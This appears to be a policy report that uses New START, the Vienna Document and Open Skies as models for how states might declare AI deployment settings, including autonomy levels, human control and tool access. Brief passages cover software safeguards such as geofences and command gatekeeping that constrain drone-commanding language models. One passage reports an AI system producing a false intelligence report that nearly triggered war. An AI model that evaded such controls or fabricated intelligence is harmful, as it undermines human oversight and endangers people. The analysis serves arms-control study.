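# Military information exchanges as models for declaring how AI systems are deployed

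## What an AI deployment configuration is and why a rival would want it described

In military information exchanges, states, including rivals, tell one another about their armed forces, such as how many missiles they hold, where a brigade is based, and when a large exercise will begin. Three well-known examples date from the end of the Cold War and after. New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons. The Vienna Document covers conventional forces in Europe. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members flew unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. In each case, governments that distrusted one another agreed on a level of detail they could accept.

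Armed forces now use artificial intelligence for tasks from drafting memos to commanding drones, and states might describe that AI to each other much as they do their forces in military information exchanges. They would describe its *AI deployment configuration*, which is how people have set a model up for use: how autonomously it acts, who controls it, which tools and data it can reach, and what task it is for. The model itself is only the trained program, such as the large language model (LLM) behind a chatbot, which takes in text and produces text.

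### One model, two jobs

In August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, to GenAI.mil, its platform of AI tools for staff. According to Executive Gov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, the department intends it for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and more than 3 million people could use it. An officer types a request and reads the reply. A wrong reply causes harm only if the officer doesn't notice the error and acts on it.

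Two groups of defence companies included OpenAI's open-source model in their bids for a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-commanded drone swarms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026). A diagram in one bid shows the software between the human operator and the machines, in a section titled "Orchestrator". A commander says something like "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east" (USVs are unmanned surface vessels), and the model turns the words into digital instructions. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said that the model would only translate commands and would not operate the swarm or take part in targeting.

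These are two different models, since the bidders used the open-source one and not OpenAI's most advanced, but one model can do both jobs. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a server that offers any LLM 98 drone functions, such as taking off or flying to a coordinate. Using it, general-purpose models from five companies flew real quadcopters on a mission they had not met before and succeeded in all ten attempts.

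A safety test of the model alone would miss most of what separates the staff assistant from the drone commander. Testers typically put prompts to a model and judge the replies. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) concede in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that this gives only a partial view of what the model can do. Ramos Silva and Burke put their safeguards in the server, which validates every command, asks for confirmation of destructive ones and enforces a geofence, a boundary that the aircraft may not cross. In 110 trials of that boundary, no aircraft left the permitted zone. The server kept the aircraft inside, so if the geofence were removed, the same model would have the same test scores but no such limit.

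The server also caused failures. Some flights on longer missions went wrong because the tools reported on the mission as a whole while the server tracked only single legs, and the models acted on those reports. Questioning the models would not have revealed this fault. Ramos Silva and Burke also describe an experiment on small electronic devices, in which another team collected commands from five LLMs and ran the same commands through different gatekeeping software. The ordinary checks stopped none of 138 attempts to use a capability beyond the permitted ones, and a stricter set stopped all of them.

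Testing the complete system is better but still awkward. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) notes that identical inputs may produce different swarm behaviour, so researchers have to report success rates over repeated runs.

Tests of a model have some value, but a rival cannot learn from them how the other side uses it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a simulation in which five off-the-shelf LLMs played national decision-makers and all of them escalated. That result matters to a commander who takes advice from such a model, but little to a clerk who uses it to format travel orders.

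### What a declaration could describe

A *declaration* is a state's formal statement to another state about its own forces or systems, and a *field* is one item in the agreed format that the state fills in. Three fields are obvious candidates for a declaration about AI.

*Autonomy level* is how far a system acts without a person deciding on each action. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision, separate from the model's capability. Their worked example holds the model, tools, computer and request fixed and changes only the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator plans and calls on the software for help, while a consultant comments and leaves the planning to the software. Another scale, by Morris and colleagues and reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), names the AI's role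 instead. It puts the consultant at level 2 and the collaborator at level 3, whereas Feng and colleagues put them the other way round. Two states that both declared "level 3" could therefore mean different things.

The *human-control arrangement* is who can authorise, supervise and stop a system, and at what point. It differs from autonomy because Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system, so an agent that needs approval at every step may be getting it from a machine. The arrangement can also change while the hardware stays the same. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission alone. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. Its chief executive said in 2023 that the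 operator must make the final call on each target, which puts the person "in the loop". The Pentagon has three categories for such weapons (autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous), and the Altius could plausibly fall into any of them, depending on its users' orders.

*Tool category* is a broad class of things an AI system can do beyond producing text, such as running code or moving a vehicle. Feng and colleagues imagine one program that can call only a calculator but runs all day without supervision, and another that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback. Someone who knew only their autonomy levels would wrongly worry more about the first. Deployments also gain tools over time. GenAI.mil supported more than 100,000 custom AI agents by July 2026, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), so "chat assistant for staff" was already an incomplete description of what people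 did on the platform.

### Describing, limiting and checking

A declaration of this kind would be a *confidence-building measure*, an often voluntary step that reduces the risk of conflict by sharing information or opening channels of communication, without limiting arms. War on the Rocks (2026) traces the practice to the years after the Cuban Missile Crisis, beginning with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. An *arms limit*, by contrast, is a promise to hold at most a certain number of a weapon, to hold none, or not to use it in certain ways.

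*Verification* means finding out whether a state has kept its promise or told the truth. Governments do it with inspectors and with *national technical means*, their own satellites and other remote sensors. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25. The two looked identical from outside, so experts developed equipment to tell them apart by their neutron signatures. Checks like this rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, and Fujimoto and Benz argue that nothing comparable exists for AI.

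That is one reason to begin with description. Another is that great powers have little appetite for new limits now that New START has expired, according to War on the Rocks. A state would also have less reason to lie about a fully autonomous drone fleet than under a ban, because owning one would break no promise. It might still want to look more careful than it is.

A *data exchange* is a standing arrangement in which states swap declarations in an agreed format at agreed times. The routine matters as much as the content because it lets the recipient compare this year's entry with last year's and see what changed. Shoker and colleagues use the term more broadly for military AI, proposing that states share the results of evaluations and of red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. Such results would be useful, but they describe models, and for the reasons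 above a rival would still have to guess what the other side has connected the model to.

### What the rival is afraid of

Suppose a group of armed drones crosses a ceasefire line and opens fire. The targeted state has to decide quickly whether somebody ordered the attack. The owner's claim that the software malfunctioned would be weak evidence, because an owner who had ordered the attack would say the same. Shoker and colleagues suggest that the claim may be more credible if the owner had already disclosed the weakness behind the incident. This seems right, but they cite no incident in which disclosure worked, and a cynical state could disclose a weakness in order to have the excuse ready.

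The opposite mistake is to see a human decision where there is none. Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite an American rule requiring a human in the loop, when no such rule exists. The U.S. Department of War instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A foreign planner who believes in the rule will read every American strike as somebody's choice and look for the intention behind it. He may also count on a pause before the next strike, in which a warning could still reach the person about to decide.

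Outside observers cannot always tell whether a weapon is operating autonomously. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, in Libya. According to Just Security, the drones reportedly engaged convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to the operator, and some analysts concluded that they were fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's strikes.

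An AI system can also create a risk of war without being connected to a weapon. In spring 2026, while the American military was operating against Iran, an AI system produced a false intelligence report that brought Washington and Beijing close to war, according to War on the Rocks. A declaration that covered only weapons would leave out the kind of system that produced that report.

### Safe to give, informative to receive

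Any entry in a declaration faces two tests. It is *safe to give* if a hostile reader cannot use it to defeat or deceive the system, and *informative to receive* if it gives the recipient reason to think differently. The *likelihood ratio* measures how informative an entry is. It is the probability that a state would make the entry if the claim behind it is true, divided by the probability that it would do so if the claim is false. If a state with strict human control and a state with none would both write the same words, the ratio is 1 and the recipient learns nothing from them.

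To support a claim that a person approves every strike, a state could cite the Pentagon's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment. This is safe because the phrase is already public, but it gives a rival almost no information, since a drone that waits for approval and one that does not could both meet the standard. Just Security notes that American diplomats at the United Nations described the standard in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

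The state could instead write that an operator has 40 seconds (an invented figure) to approve each target over a radio link, and that the drones fly home if the link fails. The recipient might confirm some of this by watching exercises, but it would also learn that jamming the link for a minute sends the drones home. This is the *transparency-security trade-off*, in which information sufficient to show compliance may also help an attacker. An entry with an intermediate level of detail, such as "a person approves each target", reveals less, but it is harder to check, and a clever opponent would still look for a link to jam.

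Some fields are less sensitive to disclose. Knowing that a staff assistant has no connection to any weapon is useful to the recipient, if it can believe the claim, and gives an attacker little help.

Entries that are harmless one at a time may still be dangerous together. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* relays a hypothetical from Garrett Lee, a sales executive at Broadcom. An organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments, each properly protected. Someone asks the system which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the answer is an assessment of vulnerabilities that no single document contained. Lee sells security products and was talking about a military's own files, but a rival could do the same with a set of declarations. The safety test therefore has to cover the whole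 set and whatever the rival already knows.

Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans must stay involved in major military decisions, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The same month, the Pentagon announced progress on software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). That system also involves a human, but the two governments have no agreed format for stating what the operator decides and what the software does without the operator's approval.

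## How New START described nuclear forces without exposing operations

The limits in New START could work only if each side had a reliable count of the other's nuclear forces. The United States and Russia signed the treaty in April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and *New START*, an encyclopedia entry, gives 5 February 2026 as the treaty's expiry date.

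New START's main text has sixteen articles. The working rules are in a Protocol, whose ten Parts the U.S. Department of War lists on its website. Part Two contains the categories of data that each side had to declare. Part Four lists the *notifications*, the messages that reported changes or planned activities between regular declarations. The State Department explained these provisions to the Senate in *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. It gives the American interpretation from before the treaty took effect, so it is good evidence of the rules and of the U.S. government's reasons for them, but not of how they worked in practice.

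### What counted as one

Each side had seven years to meet three limits: 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The limit of 800 was meant to stop either side from keeping a large stock of empty launchers that it could load quickly.

For a missile, "deployed" meant roughly "in its launcher", regardless of how quickly it could be fired. If a crew took the missile out for maintenance, both the missile and the launcher became non-deployed.

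New START used "warhead" as a unit of account. Each reentry vehicle on a deployed missile counted as one warhead, whether it held a nuclear weapon or a conventional explosive. A reentry vehicle is the part of a missile's front section that carries the weapon through the atmosphere to its target. Inspectors therefore had to count reentry vehicles but did not have to find out what was in them.

Earlier treaties counted warheads differently. The START treaty of 1991 counted every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, even if a particular missile carried fewer. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 let each government use its own method to decide which warheads were deployed. New START required both sides to count the reentry vehicles actually on each missile.

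Bombers were an exception. Neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so counting the weapons actually loaded would have given zero. The negotiators agreed to count one warhead for each bomber, although a bomber can carry many more. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* defends the discount by arguing that bombers are too slow for a first strike. The total of 1,550 therefore did not measure how many weapons a country could deliver, but both sides knew this and applied the same rule.

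The negotiators also had to decide when a new weapon began to count. A silo counted once its door was in place and closed, a submarine's launchers once the submarine was in the water, and a bomber once its airframe first left the building where it was assembled. All of these events happen outdoors, where a satellite has some chance of detecting them.

### The database and the messages that kept it current

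The two sides first exchanged diagrams of their sites, within 45 days of signing the treaty. By 22 March 2011, 45 days after the treaty took effect, each gave the other a full set of data on its forces as of 5 February. They also exchanged photographs of any type of weapon they had not already photographed for the older START treaty. After that, each side sent a complete update every six months.

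Between updates, the two governments sent notifications in standard formats, mostly through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the offices they use for such messages. The U.S. Government publishes the annex that contains these formats, numbered 2 to 43. The most important is Format 3, which reports a change in the database. The sender fills in:

- the type and category of the item
- the name and coordinates of the place where the change happened
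- the submarine or launcher concerned, where there is one
- the item's unique identifier
- the change in the number of items, and the total after the change
- the date

The reason for the change goes under "Remarks", and only "if necessary". An American officer reading a Russian message could therefore learn which missile had left which silo, and on what day, without being told why.

Some fields made mistakes easier to catch. The sender had to give both the change and the new total, so the recipient could check that the previous total plus the change equaled the new one. Every message also had a serial number, so a gap in the sequence would reveal a missing message. A reference field linked each message to earlier ones about the same events. If an entry was unclear, the recipient could ask about it in Format 41, and the sender had to reply with a clarification or correction in Format 42.

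A *unique identifier* is a number assigned to a single missile or bomber. Without identifiers, a declaration of 50 missiles at a base would be true if any 50 missiles were there, and a state could try to pass off an undeclared missile as a declared one. With identifiers, the database listed each missile and bomber individually, so an inspector who found a missile with the wrong number could identify an error or a violation without counting the rest of the force.

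Deadlines depended on what the recipient needed to do with the information. When a missile went in or out of its launcher, the owner had five days to report it. That was soon enough for record-keeping, but the report was of little use to an attacker because an empty silo might be full again by the time it arrived. When a solid-fuelled missile was about to leave its factory, the owner had to give 48 hours' notice so that the other side could follow the movement by satellite.

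### What each side kept to itself

None of the 42 formats has a field for missile targets, war plans, alert procedures or warhead designs. The table lists these four omissions and a fifth alongside what each side declared.

| Subject | What each side declared | What it withheld | Why the other side could check the limits without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | Numbers, types, bases, and technical data such as length and diameter | Targets | A missile counted as one wherever it was aimed. |
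| Bomber exercises | The air bases taking part in a major exercise, and when it began and ended | War plans | The limits applied to what a country owned, and a plan adds nothing to that. |
| Readiness | Whether a missile was in its launcher | Alert procedures | A loaded missile counted as one whether its crew needed minutes or hours to fire it. |
| Warheads | The number on deployed missiles | Warhead design | Each reentry vehicle counted as one, whatever its contents. |
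| Mobile forces | The home base of each mobile launcher and submarine | Positions on patrol | A launcher stayed on the books of its base while it was away. |

Declaring the coordinates of missile silos in the database gave away little, even though anyone planning an attack would want them. Silos are large concrete structures that stay in one place for decades, and each side had long been photographing the other's from space. A missile on a truck, however, survives only if the enemy does not know where it is, so the treaty did not restrict where loaded mobile launchers could go. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* defends this freedom by arguing that missiles able to survive an attack are stabilising.

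If a bomber visited a place outside national territory for more than 24 hours, New START required its owner to report which aircraft it was, its home base and its time of arrival. The owner could give the specific location or choose from a list of ten regions, such as "Northern Europe" or "East Asia". The report could therefore identify the aircraft exactly but give only a rough location, which shows that one form can require different levels of detail for different items.

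New START provided for some disclosure about readiness. Under Article VIII, a state that thought its own actions might look ambiguous had to address the ambiguity, for instance by announcing in advance that it was raising the readiness of its forces. The weakness of this duty was that it began only when the state itself decided that its behaviour was ambiguous. If the other side was worried, it could take the matter to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a joint body for questions about the treaty.

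The United States could learn from the New START database how many missiles Russia had, but not whether Russia was about to fire one. The treaty is therefore a precedent for declaring drones by number, type and base, but a poor one for declaring human control over AI systems. An entry on who can authorise an AI system to attack, and how fast, looks much more like an alert procedure than a missile count, which makes it close to the sort of information the two countries left out.

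### Inspections and flight-test data

Each side could check the other's entries through up to 18 inspections a year, ten of Type One and eight of Type Two. Type One inspections took place at bases for missiles, submarines and nuclear bombers, where inspectors checked the numbers and types of weapons and the warheads on them. Type Two inspections covered weapons that were not deployed and those the owner claimed to have converted or destroyed. Inspectors could also return to a site that was no longer on the list to see whether it was still out of use.

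To preserve surprise, the notice of an inspection gave the airport or other point of entry, the time of arrival and the names of the team, but not the site. The team leader named the site on a paper form after landing, and the team chose the individual launcher on another form. At a base for mobile missiles, the team could even pick a shelter that the host had declared empty.

The inspecting government also had to share information. To get its inspectors accepted, it had to send the other government their names, dates and places of birth, and passport numbers. The other government could object to individuals.

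Separately from the inspections, the two sides exchanged some *telemetry*, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight. By mutual agreement, they did so for the same number of launches on each side, up to five a year. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 2* (2012) dealt with how much data each side had to provide for a launch, so the negotiators were still adjusting the level of detail after the treaty was in force.

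Neither side needed telemetry to check the three limits, since inspectors could count reentry vehicles directly. That probably made it easier to restrict how much telemetry they exchanged. But the telemetry they did exchange had to be usable. The annex has a format for reporting that a recording is incomplete or of poor quality, including the time intervals affected, and others for buying playback equipment from the other side and requesting training in how to use it. Raw data from a rival's machine may be worthless to someone who lacks the equipment to read it, and the same would be true of an AI system's logs.

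### One missile's record

Take an imaginary Russian missile, number 417, which uses solid fuel, travels on a truck and carries three warheads.

At least 48 hours before a missile leaves the factory, Russia sends a Format 9 notification giving the missile's type and number, the factory's name and coordinates, and the date of exit. American analysts can watch the gate by satellite. They will see only a sealed launch canister, but nobody has to open it, because the counting rules treat a canister that has left the plant where it was loaded as containing a missile until someone launches the missile or removes it for elimination.

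The missile may spend up to 30 days in transit between declared sites. It becomes deployed when the crew at its base puts it on a launcher. Russia has five days to report this in Format 3, and its totals rise by one missile and three warheads.

The truck then drives into the forest on patrol. Russia sends nothing, because no format exists for a patrol, and the database still lists 417 as "based" at the same place. Some months later the truck comes back and the crew removes the missile for repairs. Russia sends another Format 3 within five days, and the totals fall again. They rise when the missile returns to its launcher.

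An American team lands in Russia and names this base for inspection. The staff tell the team how many reentry vehicles each deployed missile carries, which the Americans could not see from space. The team chooses the launcher that holds missile 417. Before the inspectors look at the front section, the Russian crew covers the reentry vehicles. The annex on inspections defines hard covers, soft covers and a combination of the two. The inspectors see three covered objects, which matches the briefing, but learn almost nothing about the weapons underneath.

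Suppose the Russians say that a fourth object is ballast. The inspectors can test it with radiation detection equipment to confirm that it is not nuclear. They use the detector to show that an object is not a warhead, and they count everything else as a warhead. A detailed measurement of a real warhead might reveal something about its design, but testing ballast doesn't carry that risk.

If Russia later fires missile 417 in a test, it announces the launch in Format 15, giving the planned date, the launch area and the area where any reentry vehicles will come down. The format has no field for the purpose of the test. After the flight, Russia sends a final Format 3 to remove the missile from the records.

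The Americans now know when this missile left the factory, where it was based, when it was out of its launcher and how many warheads it carried on the day of the inspection. They still don't know where it patrolled or which city it was aimed at.

### Who saw what

The treaty partner received the whole database, including numbers, types, coordinates, identifiers, site diagrams and every notification. Inspectors received more, but only about the place they were visiting. Hosts gave them the warhead figures for individual missiles in a briefing at the base, and only inspectors saw the covered reentry vehicles. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* notes that information from such briefings was part of the "declared data" that inspectors had the right to check. A host therefore could not excuse a wrong figure by saying that it appeared only in the briefing.

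The public received much less information. Either government could publish the totals for the three limits and data about its own weapons. It needed agreement in the commission to publish anything else it had learned about the other side's forces. The two governments had to keep coordinates, unique identifiers and site diagrams between themselves unless both agreed otherwise.

Each side had reason to show the document to its main nuclear rival but withhold it from its own citizens. The rival already had satellites and was giving the same information in return. Publication would also have given the coordinates to third countries and terrorist groups, which would have offered no information in exchange. Whether a declaration about AI is safe to give likewise depends on who receives it. Details that a state could exchange with a rival might be unsafe to post on a website, where every other state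 and every hacker could read them.

### Why coarse data was enough

Five features made such limited data useful: countable objects, slow change, fixed places, agreed definitions and an independent view from satellites. The treaty created only some of these, and the rest followed from the nature of the weapons.

Long-range missiles can be counted because they are large and expensive, come from a few factories, and cannot be copied like computer files. Once the parties had given each missile a number, they could establish exactly how many there were. Drones can be numbered too, but the model that directs a drone is a computer file, and a rival would learn very little about what the copies were doing by counting them.

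Nuclear forces also change slowly. Building a missile takes months, and converting a submarine or bomber requires work in a yard or hangar, so a report every six months, with corrections in between, could stay mostly accurate. An AI system's setup can change in an afternoon, when somebody adds a tool or removes an approval requirement. A five-day reporting deadline is short for a missile that has left its silo, but a drone unit could switch to a more autonomous mode, fight a battle and switch back before the report was due.

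Mobile weapons still had fixed bases. The treaty defined a missile base partly by its maintenance facility, because launchers cannot operate for long without one. Both sides could therefore list bases in the database and inspect them, wherever the submarines or trucks were that day. The drones in an AI-directed swarm also need depots, but the software might run on the drones, in a command vehicle or in a data centre in another country, and it could move between them without leaving anything for a satellite to photograph.

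The negotiators put a great deal of work into agreeing on definitions. Part One of the Protocol defines 90 terms in English and Russian, including "distinguishable". Some B-52H bombers carried nuclear weapons and others did not, and the two versions had to be distinguishable. If the real difference between two such aircraft was hidden inside, the owner had to provide an external one that inspectors could see, so that the rival state could classify the aircraft. An AI equivalent might be a visible difference between drones that can attack without approval and drones that cannot, but the mark would be useful only if changing the software could not turn one kind into the other.

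The treaty's 90 definitions left gaps. If a new kind of long-range weapon did not fit them, either side could raise it in the commission, but the owner did not have to delay deployment while the two sides discussed it. The United States had said during the negotiations that it would not consider certain future non-nuclear weapons to be covered by the treaty. Definitions of AI systems are likely to become outdated much sooner than those of missiles did.

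Finally, each side had its own satellites. Under Article X, neither side could blind or jam the other's satellites, or hide things in ways that prevented their use for checking compliance. The rule on hiding things did not apply to covers and shelters in ordinary use at missile bases, since banning them would have disrupted normal operations. Satellite images could not show how many reentry vehicles were inside a missile, so inspectors had to check. But the images could reveal an undeclared silo or submarine, and a state that left one out of its declaration could not know whether the other side had photographed it.

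The negotiators sometimes set limits on what inspectors could not check. The treaty exempted test bombers from inspection, so it allowed each side no more than ten of them. Satellite photographs would not help a rival verify the autonomy level of an armed drone, and without some new kind of inspection, the rival would have nothing to count the way inspectors counted covered warheads under New START.

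## How the Vienna Document and Open Skies set their level of detail

Through New START, two governments learned about each other's missiles. Armies are harder to describe because they have hundreds of thousands of people who train, move and go home all year, and a neighbour mostly wants to know whether any of this is preparation for an attack. European states, the United States and Canada agreed on two ways to find out. Each state describes its own forces in agreed terms under the Vienna Document, and the Open Skies Treaty let members see for themselves from aircraft carrying cameras of limited resolution.

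The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has 57 participating states, produced the Vienna Document. The current edition, *Vienna Document 2011 on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2011), is a political commitment, not a treaty. It covers forces in Europe and Central Asia, so the United States declares its brigades in Germany but not those in Texas. According to the encyclopedia entry *Vienna Document*, full updates stopped after war broke out between Russia and Ukraine in 2014.

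### How far down the chain of command

By 15 December each year, every state sends all the others a description of its forces as they will stand on 1 January. It names each formation (an army, corps or division) and each unit (a brigade or regiment), and shows which reports to which. A brigade has a few thousand soldiers, and the description does not list the battalions and companies inside it separately.

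For each formation and combat unit of the land forces, the state fills in:

- its name and its place in the chain of command
- whether it is active
- the peacetime location of its headquarters
- its authorised peacetime strength
- the number of each type of major weapon it has, such as tanks, other armoured vehicles, helicopters and artillery of 100 mm calibre or more

Authorised strength is the number of people a unit is supposed to have, so a brigade with 4,000 posts and 2,600 soldiers is correctly declared as having 4,000. The entry for whether a unit is active is almost as coarse, because a unit counts as non-active only if it has 15 per cent or less of its authorised combat strength. A foreign reader learns how large an army is on paper and where it is based, but cannot easily tell a brigade that is ready to deploy from one with a third of its posts empty. New START had a similar gap,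 since it left out alert procedures.

States also report planned reinforcements, but only those that will last more than 21 days and add more than 1,000 troops to a unit or 3,000 to a formation. An extra 3,000 soldiers who arrive at a brigade for 20 days therefore do not appear in the annual exchange. In the 1992 edition, which the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, has published online, the troop thresholds were 1,500 and 5,000. Negotiators got more detail from this field by lowering the two numbers, which is much easier than agreeing on a new field.

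Military information exchanges work only if everybody means the same thing by "tank". The *CFE Treaty* (1990), which limited conventional weapons in Europe, defines a battle tank as a tracked armoured vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has a gun of at least 75 mm that can turn full circle. The definition uses physical features rather than how well the tank shoots, so two officers from hostile armies could check it with a weighbridge and a tape measure and get the same answer.

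The Vienna Document uses yes-or-no fields for more sensitive features. States exchange photographs and a short data sheet for each type of weapon. The sheet for a new tank gives the gun's calibre and the vehicle's weight, but only a "yes" or "no" for night vision and additional armour. A rival learns that the crew can see in the dark but not how far, and that the tank has extra armour but not what would penetrate it. These fields are the closest thing in the older exchanges to what a state might say about an AI system, for instance that it can or cannot move a vehicle.

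The Vienna Document's list of weapons suits a war fought with tanks and guns. It has no category of its own for drones, and it omits warships. A state that replaced two tank battalions with drone operators would report fewer tanks, and its neighbours might mistake this for disarmament.

### Budgets, plans and new weapons

Besides the annual exchange, which describes the present, two other parts of the document cover states' plans. Each December, states declare how many new weapons of each type they plan to bring into service in the coming year, and whether these will replace or add to existing ones. Under the chapter on defence planning, they also describe their defence policy, the planned size and structure of their forces, and their military budgets. They report spending in the categories of a standard United Nations form, with estimates for later years, and other states may ask questions.

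Budget categories are very coarse. The total for research and development might include a new missile, a better field kitchen and a programme that lets drones choose their own routes, and no outsider could separate them. The total is still useful for checking other entries. If a state says that it will equip four new brigades next year but its procurement budget stays flat, the discrepancy needs explaining.

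The first state to deploy a new type of major weapon in the area must also demonstrate it to all the others within a year. A state that later buys the same weapon doesn't have to demonstrate it, because the others have already seen it. The host state decides what the guns fire at and which hatches stay closed.

Demonstrations work for tanks because a tank in a depot is physically much like the one on the demonstration field. They would work less well for AI, because a drone that waits for its operator's approval in front of foreign visitors could be physically identical to one that never waits.

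### What an exercise threshold leaves unseen

Large exercises worry neighbours because they look like the early stages of an invasion. States therefore give notice before any exercise that reaches a certain size, and they invite foreign observers to larger ones. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* lists the notification thresholds as 9,000 troops, 250 battle tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces, any one of which is enough. The table uses troops and tanks to show how the duties grow with size.

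| Size of the exercise | What the state running it must do |
|---|---|
| Below every threshold | Nothing |
| At least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | Notify all other states at least 42 days ahead |
| At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Also invite observers from all other states |
| More than 40,000 troops or 900 tanks | Hold no more than one such exercise in three years |

States must give notice of amphibious landings and parachute assaults that involve at least 3,000 troops, presumably because a smaller force can do more damage if it arrives by surprise. The same field can have different thresholds depending on how dangerous the activity is.

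A state that trains 16,000 troops with 280 tanks near a border in a single exercise must give 42 days' notice and invite observers. If it splits the same force into two exercises in neighbouring districts, each with 8,000 troops and 140 tanks, both are below every threshold and the state sends no notice.

The rule against splitting one exercise into two counts troops together if they take part in the same exercise activity under a single operational command. Satellites can photograph both columns of tanks but not the relationship between their headquarters, so a suspicious neighbour would struggle to prove that the two exercises were really one. Armies also have innocent reasons to train brigade by brigade, and a neighbour that called every pair of exercises a trick would often be wrong.

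The rules themselves allow another way round the threshold, which is to hold an exercise at short notice. If commanders call an exercise without warning the troops involved, the state has to notify the others only when it begins, rather than 42 days ahead, and has to invite observers only if it lasts longer than 72 hours. All 16,000 troops could leave their barracks under one command on a Monday morning and return by Wednesday night, and the state would only have to notify its neighbours on Monday, without inviting them to observe.

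The exemption makes sense because an army cannot test how fast its soldiers react to an alarm if they read about it six weeks earlier. But it depends on whether the troops knew in advance, which outsiders cannot see, and a general may have known for months about an exercise that surprises the troops. The PIR Center (2022), a Russian think tank, suggests that Russia could be more open about its unannounced readiness checks.

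Over time, states have extended notification to smaller military activities. In 1975, under the *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament*, part of the Helsinki Final Act, they notified each other of manoeuvres above 25,000 troops. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 2320.01C* (2006), an instruction to the American armed forces, mentions a later OSCE decision on states voluntarily giving notice of their largest activity below the threshold. But even with a threshold of 5,000 troops, a state could hold exercises of 4,900 without having to give notice.

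A notification threshold allows states to learn something when no notification arrives. If a neighbour follows the rules and has sent no notification, other states can infer that it is not planning a large exercise in the next six weeks, except possibly one that its own troops don't know about. They can infer nothing about smaller activities, and the inference is only as reliable as the neighbour's record of following the rules.

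All these thresholds count people and heavy weapons, so three hundred operators with several thousand drones would not reach any of them. A threshold for AI would have to measure something else, perhaps a change in what a system is allowed to do without approval.

### Asking for a closer look

Below the thresholds, a worried state has to ask. The Vienna Document provides for this in three ways.

Under the Vienna Document, a state can ask another to explain unusual military activity, and the other state must reply within 48 hours. It can also carry out an *inspection* by sending a small team to an area where it suspects a notifiable exercise is under way. The team gives at least 36 hours' notice and may look from the ground, the air or both for up to 48 hours. Finally, the state can make an *evaluation visit* to a particular unit to check its entry in the annual exchange. It gives at least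 five days' notice, and the unit's commander briefs the visitors on its personnel and major weapons, some of which they see.

Quotas limit the number of inspections and evaluation visits. A state has to accept only three inspections a year in total, so one that has received all three by April can refuse any inspection of a suspicious exercise in October. It must also accept one evaluation visit a year for every 60 units it declares, or part of 60, up to a maximum of 15. A state that declares 130 units therefore accepts three visits, which lets its neighbours check about one entry in 43. The sample is small, but the state doesn't know in advance which units the visitors will choose, so an error in any entry could embarrass it.

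Inspectors also have no right to enter sensitive sites or to look inside vehicles and aircraft. They can establish that a brigade is in a valley with about 40 tanks, which was what the neighbours wanted to know. Under the same rules, an inspector beside a drone control vehicle could count its antennas but could not see the settings, on a screen inside, that determine whether a person approves each strike.

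### One flight under Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty lets the observing state choose where to look. The Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) contains the text signed in Helsinki in March 1992. Every member has a yearly quota of flights it must accept. The quota was 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus as a group, 12 for Germany and two for Portugal. No member may use more than half of another's quota. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the example of Spain, which has a quota of four, so a single state can fly over it at most twice a year.

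The members' first distribution of flights focused on Russia and Belarus. They allocated 28 flights over those two countries, three fewer than the treaty allowed at that stage. They allocated four over the United States, all to Russia and Belarus.

Before Russia withdrew from Open Skies, Norway notified Russia and every other member at least 72 hours before its team arrived for a flight over Russia. The notice gave the time and place the team would enter the country, the aircraft it would use, roughly how far it wanted to fly, and who would be on board, but not the route.

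The Norwegians submit their planned route at the airfield at least 24 hours before take-off. Russia has four hours to accept it or propose changes. It can raise problems such as bad weather or a closed airfield, but no change may put any point of its territory out of view, including areas closed to ordinary aircraft. If the two sides still disagree eight hours after the route was submitted, the Norwegians can go home without losing a flight from their quota.

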